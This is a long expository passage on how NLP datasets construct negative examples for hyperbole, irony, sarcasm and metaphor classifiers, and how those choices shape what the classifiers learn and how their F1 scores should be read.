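# How negative examples are built in NLP datasets, and what classifiers learn from them

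## What a negative example is and the ways of getting one

A text classifier assigns labels to pieces of text. A binary classifier decides whether each text has a particular property, called the target label, such as whether a sentence exaggerates or a tweet is ironic. Developers usually collect examples rather than write rules. They gather texts that have the target label (the positives) and texts that supposedly do not (the negatives, or together the negative class), and a learning algorithm fits a function that separates the two groups.

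A negative example is one that does not meet the definition of the positive class. In a hyperbole dataset, almost any sentence qualifies, so whoever builds the dataset has to choose which ones to include. They can rewrite each exaggeration in literal terms, keep the sentences that annotators judged not to be hyperbole, or take text from a different source. This procedure, the construction of the negative class, determines which differences between the two classes a classifier can learn.

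### Training and scoring

Troiano, Strapparava and colleagues (2018) introduced a hyperbole dataset named HYPO in *A Computational Exploration of Exaggeration* and trained several simple classifiers on it, including logistic regression. In the simplest version, they represented each sentence as nine numbers, for qualities such as how easily its words call up an image and how far apart its words are in meaning. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p that the sentence is hyperbolic. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, a measure of error that equals −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Neural networks such as BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, compute their own features instead of using hand-picked ones, but developers commonly train them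 with the same kind of loss.

Nothing in that cost refers to exaggeration. Without negatives, a classifier that answered "hyperbole" to everything would pay nothing at all. With them, and with ample data and a flexible enough model, the odds that training approaches for a text x are

p / (1 − p) = [share of positives / share of negatives] × [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)]

The negatives sit in the denominator. Replace them while keeping every positive, and the function to be learned changes too.

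To score a classifier, developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set. Suppose the set has 100 sentences, 20 of them hyperbolic, and the classifier flags 25, of which 15 are hyperboles. Precision, the share of flagged items that are right, is 15/25 or .60. Recall, the share of true hyperboles found, is 15/20 or .75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to .67. Accuracy, the share of all 100 answers that are right, is .85, only slightly above the .80 that a classifier would get by flagging nothing.

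F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) describes a competition in which 43 teams built irony detectors for tweets. One entry had the highest precision, .880, but a recall of .071. It was usually right when it flagged a tweet as ironic, but it flagged so few that its F1 was .131. The organisers' word-counting baseline had an F1 of .589, although its accuracy was almost the same (.635, against .628 for the entry).

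Negatives affect F1 only through false alarms. If the 80 negatives in the example above were replaced with harder ones, on which the same classifier raised 30 false alarms instead of 10, recall would stay at .75, but precision would drop to .33 and F1 to .46. An F1 score therefore depends on both the classifier and the negatives, and it means little to someone who does not know what the negatives were.

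### Kinds of negative

HYPO has two of the main kinds side by side. One of its hyperboles is "Her morning jog turned into a marathon". Its *literal paraphrase*, a rewrite that says nearly the same thing without figurative language, is "Her morning jog turned into a very long run". Its *same-word negative*, which has the telltale word in a use that does not earn the label, is "There is a marathon in the city today". The word "marathon" separates the hyperbole from the paraphrase and is useless against the other sentence. With the same 709 hyperboles, Troiano and colleagues got a best F1 of .76 against paraphrases and .52 against same-word negatives. (The best accuracies they report are much closer, .72 and .68. An accuracy of .68 is hard to square with an F1 of .52 on classes of nearly equal size, so the exact width of the gap is uncertain.)

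A *near-miss negative* resembles the positives in topic or wording but lacks the property that defines them. An example from the irony competition is "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy", a sincere complaint that closely resembles the ironic "I love waking up with migraines #not".

An *absence-labelled negative* counts as negative only because nobody assigned it the target label, so it may have any other property. One example, also from the irony corpus, is "Look for the girl with the broken smile". The term describes what the label guarantees, whereas "near-miss" describes how the text compares with the positives, so one sentence can be both. The complaint about school is a near-miss that is also absence-labelled, because annotators judged whether it was ironic and recorded nothing about other figures of speech.

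Some negatives come from a different source. A researcher studying metaphor might use photo captions, such as "Two dogs are running through a field". Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, though to push language models towards figurative writing rather than to classify text. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on captions from its average on figurative sentences, rescaled the difference, and added it to the model's activity while the model processed its prompt.

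Any of these methods can let in an *unchecked positive*, an example that belongs to the target class although nobody labeled it that way. For example, one figurative-language collection includes "This office is as lively as a bustling beehive" among its literal sentences, which is an unchecked positive for anyone training a simile detector.

### Literal, or merely not ironic

*Figuratively Speaking* (Katsios, Sa and Strzalkowski, 2024) pools 13 public corpora to train detectors for metaphor, simile, sarcasm, hyperbole, idiom and irony, with the aim of identifying authors by their style. It distinguishes negatives meant to be free of all figurative language from negatives that only lack the figure under study, a distinction that dataset descriptions often leave out.

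Their example of a literal negative comes from *FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022), a dataset that pairs figurative sentences with literal ones, most of them drafted by the language model GPT-3 and checked by experts. *FLUTE* pairs "A break up can leave you with a broken heart" with the literal sentence "It's hurtful when a breakup makes you feel lonely and sad". Their example of the other sort is the sentence about the broken smile. The irony annotators correctly marked it as not ironic, but it contains a metaphor, because smiles do not literally break, and the corpus has no label for metaphor.

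The table follows the classification that Katsios and colleagues made. The counts add up their training and test portions.

| Corpus | Figures labelled | Negatives | Literal negatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVER | hyperbole | 2,219 | yes |
| HypoGen | hyperbole | 2,872 | yes |
| EPIE | idiom | 375 | yes |
| PIE-English | mainly idiom and metaphor | 1,073 | yes |
| FLUTE | sarcasm, simile, metaphor, idiom | 7,694 | yes |
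| MSD23 | simile | 4,570 | yes |
| Figurative Comparisons | simile | 951 | yes |
| MOH | metaphor | 1,229 | yes |
| Reddit Irony Corpus | irony | 1,412 | no |
| SemEval-2018 irony | irony | 2,389 | no |
| iSarcasm | sarcasm, irony, hyperbole | 4,681 (for sarcasm) | no |
| Sarcasm Corpus | sarcasm, hyperbole | 4,693 (for sarcasm) | no |
| LCC | metaphor | 4,413 | no |

Eight of the 13 corpora use literal examples as negatives, but the "yes" rows include different kinds of literal example. FLUTE gives each simile, metaphor and idiom a second literal partner that means the opposite, so it isn't a paraphrase. Zhang and Wan (2021), in *MOVER*, ran a hyperbole detector over an online sentence dictionary, had two annotators judge a sample of the sentences it flagged, and kept as negatives those that both judged not hyperbolic. These are near-miss negatives rather than rewrites, and "literal" here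 means only "not a hyperbole". Badathala, Kalarani and colleagues (2023), in *A Match Made in Heaven*, mistakenly describe the same 2,219 sentences as paraphrases.

Negative examples in the same dataset can also differ in kind. The iSarcasm corpus contains tweets that their writers labeled non-sarcastic, as well as literal rewrites of the sarcastic tweets. Katsios and colleagues treated the rewrites as literal but did not assume the same of the non-sarcastic tweets.

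The paper draws this distinction but does not measure its effect. The plan was to match the positives for each figure of speech with an equal number of negatives, half literal and half absence-labelled, but there were not enough suitable examples. The simile and idiom detectors were trained with only literal negatives, while the metaphor detector had 11,084 literal and 3,972 absence-labelled ones. Because the detectors differ in both figure of speech and mixture of negatives, and no experiment varies the mixture for a single figure, the results do not show which kind of negative a dataset builder should prefer.

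Its scores also cannot replace such an experiment, because they are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of both classes in proportion to their size. When most examples are negative, weighted F1 mostly reflects performance on the negatives. The hyperbole detector scores .96 on iSarcasm, whose test set has 6 hyperboles and 1,186 other tweets, but a program that never flagged anything would score .99.

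In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the captions they used as negatives with literal examples from the figurative datasets. The average effect stayed positive in both models, and its size differed across figures of speech. This is a reason to expect the choice of negatives to matter, though they measured how often a model wrote figuratively, not how well a classifier detected figurative language.

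### Artifacts and shortcuts

A classifier may separate positive from negative examples by something other than the target label. An *artifact* is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people made it rather than from the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences to fit assigned labels, and they often used words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions. A simple classifier given only the second sentence chose the right label for 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, where always picking the most common label gives 34%. This can happen even if every example is correct, because the artifact is a pattern across the dataset, and people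 can easily miss it when they read examples one at a time.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an artifact as an attribute a and a label y for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition is too broad on its own, because exaggeration itself changes the probability of the label "hyperbole". It must also require that the link between the attribute and the label is not part of the task.

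Some of these links are not accidents of how the dataset was built. A *co-occurring feature* is a property, often unannotated, that tends to occur with the target label. For example, hyperboles are often also metaphors, both in HYPO and outside it.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule in the classifier, not a property of the data. It scores well on a dataset by using an artifact or a co-occurring feature, and fails where that cue no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the general account, with cases from image recognition, language and game playing. In one case, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token in the picture. The hospital was a useful cue because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

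A cue can be present in the data without a model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for this by editing a suspected pattern out of a text without changing the correct label, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, they confirmed that BERT used nine of ten suspected patterns and that RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples, used six. On sentiment classification, they found no patterns that the models used.

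A classifier could score well on HYPO by detecting metaphor instead of exaggeration. Badathala and colleagues added metaphor labels to the dataset and found metaphors in 515 of the 709 hyperboles and in 107 of the 709 paraphrases. If a classifier detected metaphor perfectly and ignored exaggeration, it would identify hyperboles in those sentences with a precision of .83, a recall of .73 and an F1 of .77, slightly above the best result that Troiano and colleagues got from a trained model. On the MOVER sentences, where only 237 of 1,007 hyperboles are metaphorical, its F1 would be .38. These scores are calculated from the labels and do not show that any trained model works this way. The drop on MOVER also comes from the positives, since metaphors are even rarer among its negatives than among HYPO's. But an F1 of .77 on HYPO is not enough to tell whether a classifier is detecting hyperbole or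 metaphor.

Developers usually make their test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test can't show which of the rules a classifier has learned. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, performance fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned position.

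If every negative in a dataset is a toned-down rewrite, a random split puts the same kind of negatives in the test set, and any trace of the rewriting predicts the label as well in testing as in training. Two rules that disagree on 2% of the test sentences can differ by at most two percentage points in accuracy, even if one of them is useless on ordinary text. A larger test set built the same way gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on these sentences, but doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary text.

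Something similar happened in the MOVER project. Zhang and Wan trained their first detector on HYPO, with both paraphrases and same-word sentences as negatives, and it reached 80% accuracy on held-out HYPO sentences. When they applied it to the sentence dictionary, 69% of the flagged sentences on which their two annotators agreed were not hyperboles. Shortcuts and the rarity of hyperbole in a dictionary's example sentences may each account for part of that, since rarity lowers precision for any imperfect detector. We can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

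## Choosing what the negatives should contrast with

Rewriting the earlier odds formula with logarithms shows how much of what a classifier learns comes from each class.

### The log-odds identity

Write + for the positive class, − for the negative class and x for a text. By Bayes' rule, P(+|x) = p(x|+) P(+) / p(x), and P(−|x) has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels p(x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

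log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [p(x|+) / p(x|−)] + log [P(+) / P(−)]

The left side is the log-odds that x is positive, which is zero at even odds. The first term on the right equals log p(x|+) − log p(x|−), so it depends equally on how common such a text is among the positives and among the negatives. The last term is the log of the class ratio, which is zero for classes of equal size and log ½, or −0.69, for a dataset with two negatives per positive. Real classifiers only approach these odds.

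Suppose 2% of hyperboles contain a certain word. If 0.2% of the negatives contain it, seeing the word adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log-odds of hyperbole, which turns even odds into ten to one. If 2% of the negatives contain it too, seeing the word doesn't change the odds.

Now suppose someone trains two classifiers on the same hyperboles, one against negatives from set A and the other against an equal number from set B. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

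log-odds(A) − log-odds(B) = log [p(x|B) / p(x|A)]

The hyperboles have cancelled out, so if both classifiers are ideal, any disagreement about a sentence depends only on which set of negatives has more sentences like it. If B is full of encyclopedia sentences and A has hardly any, the classifier trained on A will rate an encyclopedia sentence as more hyperbolic than the one trained on B will.

The class ratio is a smaller problem, because developers can correct the odds for it after training, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes gives a sentence a .9 probability of being hyperbolic, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one sentence in 50 is hyperbolic where the classifier will run, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/49, a probability of about .16. Correcting for the wrong kind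 of negative is much harder, because the developer would have to know how common every sort of text is in both the training data and the text the classifier will run on.

### What each construction holds constant

A property that is equally common in both classes adds nothing to the log-odds by itself, so a dataset builder can stop a cue from being predictive on its own by keeping it equally common in positives and negatives. The table compares the negatives with the positives they accompany.

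| Negatives | Meaning | Telltale words | Other figures of speech | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal paraphrases | nearly constant | mostly missing | often missing too | varies with the rewriting | same content, different writer |
| Same-word sentences | varies | constant | uncontrolled, probably rarer | uncontrolled | usually different |
| Absence-labelled, from the same collection | varies | varies | can occur in both classes | uncontrolled | constant |
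| Sentences a detector flagged and annotators rejected | varies | partly constant | can occur in both classes | uncontrolled | constant if the positives came the same way |
| Text from elsewhere | varies | varies | varies | varies | different |

Length is hard to predict even for paraphrases. For the Chinese dataset in *Identifying Exaggerated Language* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020), three people wrote a plain version of each of 700 hyperboles, and others then exaggerated the plain versions again. The plain sentences were 2.4 characters longer than the hyperboles on average, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

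In a hyperbole dataset, the positive "Her morning jog turned into a marathon" might be paired with the paraphrase "Her morning jog turned into a very long run" as the negative. The two sentences share a topic and most of their grammar, so a classifier can't tell them apart by those features. It can succeed by recognising that nobody's morning jog is as long as a marathon, but also by treating "marathon" as a sign of hyperbole and "very" as a sign of literal language.

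The same-word sentence, "There is a marathon in the city today", also contains "marathon", so the classifier can't tell it from the hyperbole by that word alone and has to use the words around it. Ideally, it would learn that a marathon fits a city's calendar better than someone's morning routine. But it could instead learn to distinguish a story about a person from an announcement of an event.

One absence-labelled negative is "Retailers, meanwhile, are trying out a number of ways to target these shoppers". *A Match Made in Heaven* treats "target" as a metaphor here, and nothing in the sentence is exaggerated. A classifier trained on enough negatives like this one could no longer detect hyperbole by flagging every non-literal word. Troiano and colleagues, following earlier linguists, describe hyperbole as a contrast of magnitude, because it gives something more of a property than it has,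 and metaphor as a contrast of kind, because it gives something a property it doesn't have. Of these three negatives, only the one about retailers makes that distinction useful to a classifier. It leaves the topic free to vary, though, so a classifier trained on a small sample might learn to associate hyperbole with sport rather than shopping.

### The two comparisons in HYPO

Troiano and colleagues started with 804 candidate exaggerations. They invented some and found the others in cartoon scripts, advertisements, love letters, clickbait headlines and similar material. Each had to read as exaggerated without further context. For example, "It took ages to build the castle" could be literally true, so it would qualify only with a second sentence saying that the speaker's little brother destroyed the castle a few minutes later.

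They mixed the candidates with 50 plain sentences and asked five crowd workers whether each one was exaggerated. All five agreed on 58.5% of the 750 sentences that received five reliable judgments. The 709 hyperboles in HYPO are the candidates that at least three of the five called exaggerated.

The same workers provided the material for both sets of negatives. They marked the fewest words that carried the exaggeration, then rewrote the sentence without exaggerating, preferably by changing or deleting only those words. For each hyperbole, the researchers kept the rewrite that changed its grammar and meaning least, which gave 709 paraphrases. For the same-word sentences, the researchers took the words that most workers had marked and looked for other sentences containing them. They searched sources such as a copy of the English Wikipedia, because its rules require neutral and verifiable statements,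 and used Google when that failed, which gave 698 sentences.

They then trained six kinds of classifier on the hyperboles and one set of negatives at a time. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and averaging over the ten possible test parts. The inputs were the nine hand-made features described earlier, two kinds of word vector (Skip-gram and GloVe, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts), or a combination. The table gives accuracies for logistic regression and naive Bayes, which estimates how common each feature value is in each class and adds up the log ratios.

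| Features | Logistic regression, paraphrases | Logistic regression, same-word | Naive Bayes, paraphrases | Naive Bayes, same-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | .64 | .44 | .66 | .50 |
| Skip-gram | .68 | .60 | .69 | .64 |
| GloVe | .66 | .58 | .66 | .64 |
| Skip-gram + hand-made | .72 | .61 | .69 | .62 |
| GloVe + hand-made | .69 | .59 | .68 | .68 |

The best F1 scores were the .76 and .52 given earlier, but the .52 fits poorly with the same model's accuracy of .68. With its reported precision of .54 and recall of .53, the model would have found about 376 of the 709 hyperboles and mislabeled about 320 of the 698 negatives, for an accuracy of .54. Either the reported accuracy is too high or the precision, recall and F1 are too low.

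In the same experiment, support vector machines, another standard classifier, had accuracies of .02, .09 and .13 with three of the feature sets on same-word negatives, far below the .50 expected from guessing. Scores this low can arise when the test part contains mostly one class. The other class is then the majority in training, so a weak classifier that always picks the majority is nearly always wrong on the test part. If the ten parts were uneven in this way, the .44 for hand-made features would also be too low.

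The way the data was split could also have affected the paraphrase scores. If a hyperbole is in the test set and its paraphrase is in the training set, a classifier that relies on overall similarity will give the hyperbole the paraphrase's label, which is wrong. This would explain why k-nearest neighbours, which labels a sentence by its most similar training examples, did worse than guessing with both kinds of word vector (.47 and .43). Kong and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all versions of a sentence in the same set. The HYPO paper doesn't mention doing this.

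### Later scores

Biddle, Rybiński and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Privileged Information for Hyperbole Detection*, rebuilt the hand-made features and trained logistic regression on hyperboles and same-word sentences. They got a precision of .679, a recall of .745 and an F1 of .710. With classes of equal size, that is an accuracy of about .70, compared with .44 in the original experiment. Their test set had only about 140 sentences, but the resulting margin of error, roughly ±.08, is too small to explain the difference. The fall from .64 to .44 is therefore poor evidence that the hand-made features fail on same-word negatives.

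Newer models do better with both kinds of negative. *Probing for Hyperbole in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Schneidermann, Hershcovich and Pedersen, 2023) trained only a small classifier on the internal representations of unchanged pretrained models, using 1,396 hyperboles and same-word sentences. *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompted large language models without training them on HYPO. It seems to have used the paraphrase version, since it compares its results with those of *A Match Made in Heaven*.

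| Study | Negatives | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddle and colleagues | same-word | BERT | F1 .71 |
| Schneidermann and colleagues | same-word | classifier on unchanged BERT | accuracy .72 |
| Schneidermann and colleagues | same-word | classifier on unchanged RoBERTa | accuracy .78 |
| *A Match Made in Heaven* | paraphrases | BERT, large version | F1 .81 |
| *A Match Made in Heaven* | paraphrases | RoBERTa, large version | F1 .86 |
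| Zheng and colleagues | apparently paraphrases | language model, plain prompt | F1 .80 |
| Zheng and colleagues | apparently paraphrases | language model, several guided steps | F1 .91 |
| Zhang and Wan | both | BERT | accuracy .80 |

The scores with paraphrases are higher, but the models, training methods and splits also differ, and none of these later studies trained one model on each kind of negative separately, so I trust the direction of the gap more than its size. *A Match Made in Heaven* reports an improvement of about 12% over the best result of Biddle and colleagues, but part of that may come from testing against paraphrases instead of same-word sentences. The .80 from Zhang and Wan should be compared with a baseline of about .67, which is what a classifier that always answered "no" would score with two negatives for every hyperbole.

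Paraphrases are not easy for every model. With the plain prompt, the language model had a recall of .90 but a precision of only .72. If the test classes were of equal size, it labeled roughly a third of the paraphrases as hyperbolic. These errors are understandable because the crowd workers were toning down exaggerations and often left a strong statement, such as "I've told you a lot of times". A model trained on HYPO can learn what its annotators counted as hyperbole, but it can also learn the habits of people who rewrite hyperboles, and F1 alone does not distinguish the two.

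### Why paraphrases might be easier

The simplest explanation is that paraphrasing removes the telltale words. To find such words in their Chinese hyperboles, Kong and colleagues ranked each word w by P(w|+) log [P(w|+) / P(w|−)], which is its log ratio from the identity multiplied by how often it occurs. The top three were "die", "sky" and "earth". None of these words makes a sentence hyperbolic, but writers use them when they exaggerate and drop them when they paraphrase. Same-word negatives put them back into the negative class. In HYPO, logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers that used only word vectors lost between .02 and .08 in accuracy when same-word sentences replaced paraphrases. This fits the explanation, as far as those accuracies can be trusted.

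It also fits what Schneidermann and colleagues found when they gave their classifier only the representations of the marked words. Accuracy was .69 for BERT and .72 for RoBERTa, compared with .72 and .78 for whole sentences. The marked words are the same in both classes, so any success must come from context. A pretrained model's representation of each word already includes some of that context. Their data includes "I've seen this movie at least eighty thousand times" and "These products are tested at least eighty thousand times". Telling these apart requires some idea of how often people watch a film and how often factories test products.

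A classifier could also do well against paraphrases by detecting metaphor, as the earlier metaphor counts showed. One error in *A Match Made in Heaven* looks like this. A RoBERTa model trained only to detect hyperbole flagged "Her strength awoke in poets an abiding love", which is metaphorical but not hyperbolic, while a version trained on metaphor labels as well got it right. This is a reason to distrust scores on paraphrases, but it does not explain why same-word sentences should be harder. Those sentences are supposed to use the marked words literally, so a good metaphor detector should reject most of them too. (Nobody has published metaphor labels for them, and some may be less literal than intended. Schneidermann and colleagues noticed that one of their false alarms was "He thought a place awaited him in paradise".)

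The third difference is the source, which should have the opposite effect. The hyperboles come from advertisements, cartoons and love letters, and many of the same-word sentences come from Wikipedia and other web pages. In one pair, the hyperbole is "The principal is unhappy...we're cooked" and its negative is "Well cooked vegetables can be pureed easily". A classifier could separate many such pairs by tone without detecting exaggeration. Four of the nine hand-made features measure sentiment, subjectivity and emotional strength, so they should work fairly well here, which is another reason to trust the later F1 of .71 over the original accuracy of .44. The difference in source also means that same-word scores may overstate how well a model distinguishes literal from exaggerated uses of a word in text of the same style.

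Of the three explanations, the evidence best supports removed words. A cleaner test would take the same-word sentences from the same advertisements and love letters as the hyperboles, keep each hyperbole in the same fold as the sentences paired with it, and train a separate model on each set of negatives.

### Matching the negatives to the text in use

In the subtraction above, let A be the training negatives and B the non-hyperbolic text that the classifier will be used on. Sentences that are common in B but rare in A get log-odds that are too high, so the classifier raises false alarms on them. The negatives should therefore come from the kind of text the classifier will be used on. A detector for product reviews needs ordinary reviews without hyperbole as negatives, including some that use metaphors and some about actual marathons.

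In some uses, a classifier's inputs are paraphrases of one another. Zhang and Wan built a system that writes several versions of a literal sentence and uses a hyperbole detector to help choose the best one. Because the detector compares rewrites of a single sentence, HYPO's paraphrases are reasonable negatives for it, though they are a poor match for a detector that scans ordinary text.

The same project offers some evidence for sampling from natural text. The first detector, which flagged 93,297 of the online dictionary's 767,531 sentences, was right about only 31% of the checked sentences with agreed labels. Zhang and Wan then trained it further on those checked sentences, ran it over the dictionary again and kept the 17,862 sentences that passed a probability cutoff of .8. They sampled 100 of these, and 94 were hyperboles. The stricter cutoff and the additional positives must account for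 some of the improvement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the negatives.

Purely random sampling would require a lot of annotation. If one sentence in 50 is hyperbolic, annotators have to read 50,000 sentences to find 1,000 hyperboles, and many of the 49,000 negatives will be too easy to teach the classifier much. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a classifier separates photographs from random noise very accurately without learning anything meaningful about photographs. Negatives that are far from the positives also make the log ratio hard to estimate. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports experiments in which classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the two distributions were close but were often severely wrong when they were far apart, and adding data was an inefficient way to reduce the error. *Distributional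 Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites similar failures when the classes overlap little or differ in size, both of which are likely in a random sample of text.

The best negatives are not necessarily those closest to the positives. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) studies a method that fits a statistical model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples. For a fixed number of examples, the best artificial samples do not follow the same distribution as the data. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) relates this result to the "hard negatives" of language processing, which are examples that produce large changes in a classifier during training. Neither paper tests figurative language, so they don't show how to build a hyperbole dataset.

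Labelling only the sentences that a first detector flags, as Zhang and Wan did, is a workable compromise. Annotators find more hyperboles per hour, and the negatives are sentences that the detector wrongly flagged. But the result is no longer a natural sample, because it leaves out every sentence the detector did not flag, including any hyperboles it missed. Dataset builders who use this method should also label some unflagged sentences, at least for the test set.

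Paired rewriting is still useful in training because it controls the topic with very little data. Biddle and colleagues trained with HYPO's paraphrases but tested on same-word sentences. They added a training loss that pulled BERT's representation of a hyperbole towards that of another hyperbole and away from that of the second hyperbole's paraphrase. Average F1 over three runs rose from .709 to .781, and the results varied much less between runs. However, some of the model's errors on other tests seemed to come from the paraphrases. The numbers are small, but they suggest using paraphrases as extra training data and taking the test negatives from the text in use.

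Rejected candidates are another source of negatives, but dataset builders usually throw them away. Kong and colleagues deleted 117 attempted hyperboles that checkers judged not to be exaggerated or to have changed the original meaning. One was "Flowers are as red as blood", which checkers rejected because many flowers are that red. It would have been a valuable negative because it has the form of an exaggeration and comes from the same writers as the positives.

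## How literal paraphrases are written and what traces they leave

The crowd workers for HYPO toned down hyperboles that other people had written. This matters little with exaggeration, because most readers of "He eats a mountain of junk food" know what its writer meant. Sarcasm is easier to misread, and someone who misreads a sarcastic sentence will write a fluent literal version of the wrong meaning.

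### Who does the rewriting

*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) avoided this problem by having Twitter users paraphrase their own sarcastic tweets. Each user submitted one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing without sarcasm. A trained linguist then read the tweet, explanation and rewrite together and removed cases with an unclear or unjustified explanation. After this and some automatic checks, 777 of 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained. Three outside annotators also labelled each tweet in the test portion, and their majority vote missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, so outsiders could hardly have written sound paraphrases of those.

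People did not always paraphrase their own tweets carefully, even though they knew what they had meant. One person tweeted that a gambler who made "5 grand" would be fine for a while, and explained that the man had cashed out a bet that would have won 295,000. The rewrite, "He made 5 grand, but that will only last him a month", leaves out the missed winnings, which were the point. Another rewrite begins "I would have said" and adds an embarrassing scene that is not in the tweet. The rewrites average 14 words, while tweets in the collection average about 20.

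The negative class in iSarcasm consists of other tweets, not these rewrites. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) did use author rewrites as negatives. In one part of the competition, systems received a sarcastic text and its rewrite and had to pick the sarcastic one. If those rewrites were as short as the ones in iSarcasm, always picking the longer text would probably beat guessing.

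*Sarcasm SIGN* (2017) describes the same job done by freelancers who had not written the original tweets. They translated 3,000 tweets tagged #sarcasm into sincere ones, with several people working on each tweet. They mostly agreed on the core meaning, but some changed one or two words while others rephrased everything. In certain tweets, some or all of the freelancers saw no sarcasm. The researchers kept these tweets because a system that translates sarcasm should leave sincere tweets alone. In a detection dataset, these tweets and their translations would put almost the same text in both classes.

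### How FLUTE combined GPT-3 with expert correction

Crowd workers who write a literal version of a sarcastic sentence usually swap a word for its opposite or insert a "not". Chakrabarty and colleagues report that language models reached about 95% accuracy on an earlier dataset made this way, and they attribute this to simple cues such as negations and antonyms. They had a similar concern about existing metaphor data, in which the literal sentence often differed from the metaphor by one word. For FLUTE, they therefore had GPT-3 draft whole sentences from prompts that each included a few examples.

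For similes, the researchers started with a sentence such as "In fact, the assembly hall was now like a steam sauna". They replaced the comparison with the property it stands for, "hot and moist", and gave GPT-3 the property and the resulting sentence. GPT-3 produced the paraphrase "The assembly hall was now hot and moist, more so than usual". A second prompt produced the opposite, with "cold and dry". For metaphors, GPT-3 started from the metaphorical sentence. For idioms, it received the idiom and its meaning and wrote the paraphrase and the opposite together. Three experts checked the results, editing 23% of the idiom sentences and accepting 642 of 720 simile opposites.

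For sarcasm, Chakrabarty and colleagues worked in the other direction, from literal to sarcastic. They used GPT-3 to paraphrase literal sentences about unpleasant experiences, naming the emotion in the prompt. The experts accepted only 15% of the paraphrases at the first attempt and allowed up to three attempts. Crowd workers then made the smallest change that turned a paraphrase into sarcasm. For example, they changed "It's so annoying to have to hear my next door neighbors argue" to a sentence beginning "It's so pleasant". The experts edited a quarter of the sarcastic sentences.

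The two procedures create different artifacts. For similes, metaphors and idioms, GPT-3 drafted the literal sentences but usually not the figurative ones, so any pattern typical of GPT-3's writing that survived the experts' edits helps to predict the label. In one idiom example, the paraphrase lengthens the sentence from 11 words to 23 by replacing "trying to grasp at straws" with trying to "salvage the bleak and miserable situation so that it somehow looks positive". For sarcasm, both versions come from the same GPT-3 sentence, which largely removes that cue. But all the source sentences were about bad experiences, so the sarcastic version will tend to contain the cheerful word and the literal version the gloomy one. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to flag cheerful words and would then mistake sincere praise for sarcasm.

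### Paraphrases in training a hyperbole detector

Biddle and colleagues trained BERT on hyperboles and same-word sentences, and used HYPO's paraphrases only in the extra loss mentioned earlier. This loss compares three sentences at a time: an anchor a, a sentence p that should be close to the anchor, and a sentence n that should be further from it.

triplet loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m, 0)

D is the cosine distance between BERT's representations of two sentences. The triplet loss is zero when p is closer to the anchor than n is by at least the margin m. Training minimizes the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the triplet loss, where λ sets how much the paraphrases influence training.

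In one triplet, the anchor is "Inviting my mother-in-law to stay here is a recipe for disaster", the positive example p is "He eats a mountain of junk food" and the negative example n is "He eats a lot of junk food". Because p and n share a topic, BERT can only reduce the loss by representing the difference between "a mountain of" and "a lot of". If the anchor is not hyperbolic, p is a literal paraphrase, such as "Football is important to him", and n is the hyperbole it paraphrases, "Football is his oxygen".

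To find out what the detector had learned, Biddle and colleagues built HyperProbe, a set of artificial test sentences. They wrote sentence templates, filled one gap with a word that often occurs in hyperboles, let RoBERTa fill other gaps, and labelled the results by hand. The sentences fall into three groups. Extreme-case sentences contain words such as "endless" and "never", qualitative ones contain evaluative adjectives such as "toxic", and quantitative ones make comparisons, such as "my heart is as heavy as the world". The table gives F1 scores, and its last column follows from the class sizes. (The original table labels its first qualitative row "BERT", but the row's position suggests logistic regression.)

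| Test set | Sentences | Hyperbolic | Logistic regression | Plain BERT | BERT with paraphrases | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | about 140 | about half | .710 | .709 | .781 | about .67 |
| Extreme-case | 181 | 95 | .678 | .490 | .701 | .69 |
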